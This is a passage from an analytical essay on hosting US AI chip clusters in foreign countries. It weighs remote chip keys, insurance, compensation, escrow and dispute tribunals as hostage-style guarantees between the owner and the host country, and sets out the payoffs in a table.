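The host already has a key of sorts, since it controls the electricity. A digital key would be more precise, because the host could block one customer without shutting down the whole site. It would also still work if the operator flew the chips home.

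The owner's key would have a larger effect, because a host that seized the chips could not run them without it. In the worked example, the host's gain would fall to 1 whatever the size of the cluster, and the upper limit of 12.5 would disappear. The cluster would then be like the daughter in Williamson's story whom the captor has no wish to keep.

But the same key would let Washington stop every chip in the host country within minutes, whereas a ban on new chips can take a year or more to hurt. A host would be right to see this as a new threat. Keys that stayed valid for several months at a time would reduce that threat by giving the host time to negotiate or find a substitute, but they would also give a host that had seized the cluster several months of free use.

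### Who does the protection protect?

The host can respond quickly to a cutoff only by harming the cluster, so a term that protects the owner from that harm also makes the owner's promise less believable. The table shows how several terms would affect the worked example with a cluster worth 10, assuming that the host seizes the cluster if the owner cuts off supplies.

| Term | Owner's loss and gain from breaking its promise | Host's loss and gain from breaking its promise | Who keeps the promise |
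|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loses 10, gains 5 | Loses 6, gains 5 | Both |
| A private insurer repays 60% of a seized cluster | Loses 4, gains 5 | Loses 6, gains 5 | Host only |
| The host must pay 60% compensation for any seizure | Loses 4, gains 5 | Loses 12, gains 5 | Host only |
| The host must pay 60%, but only if the owner had kept its promise | Loses 10, gains 5 | Loses 12, gains 5 | Both |
| The chips need both sides' keys | Loses 10, gains 5 | Loses 6, gains 1 | Both |

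Full protection for the owner's property would make the host almost perfectly reliable and leave it with no leverage over the US government. Spare capacity in other countries, like insurance, reduces the owner's loss when one site goes offline. An American company may reasonably want all of these protections, but the host should then ask for something in return, such as a deposit in escrow.

Compensation that depends on who broke the agreement avoids the problem, and so do chips that are useless if stolen. But if the owner breaks the agreement, shared keys still leave the host with idle power plants and machines it can't use. This loss matters if governments behave like the people in Raub's experiments, who trusted more readily when a hostage would compensate them for being cheated. Money held in escrow could pay the host for the power plants.

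Any term that depends on fault needs someone to decide who was responsible. A power cut during a heatwave may result from sabotage or an overloaded grid, and an export licence may be late as punishment or because of a backlog. The tribunal that Iran and the United States set up in The Hague in 1981 still had open cases more than forty years later. AI chips lose most of their value in about four years, so a tribunal for hosted compute would have to rule within weeks and order temporary remedies, such as restored power or continued access to a model, while it heard the rest of the case.
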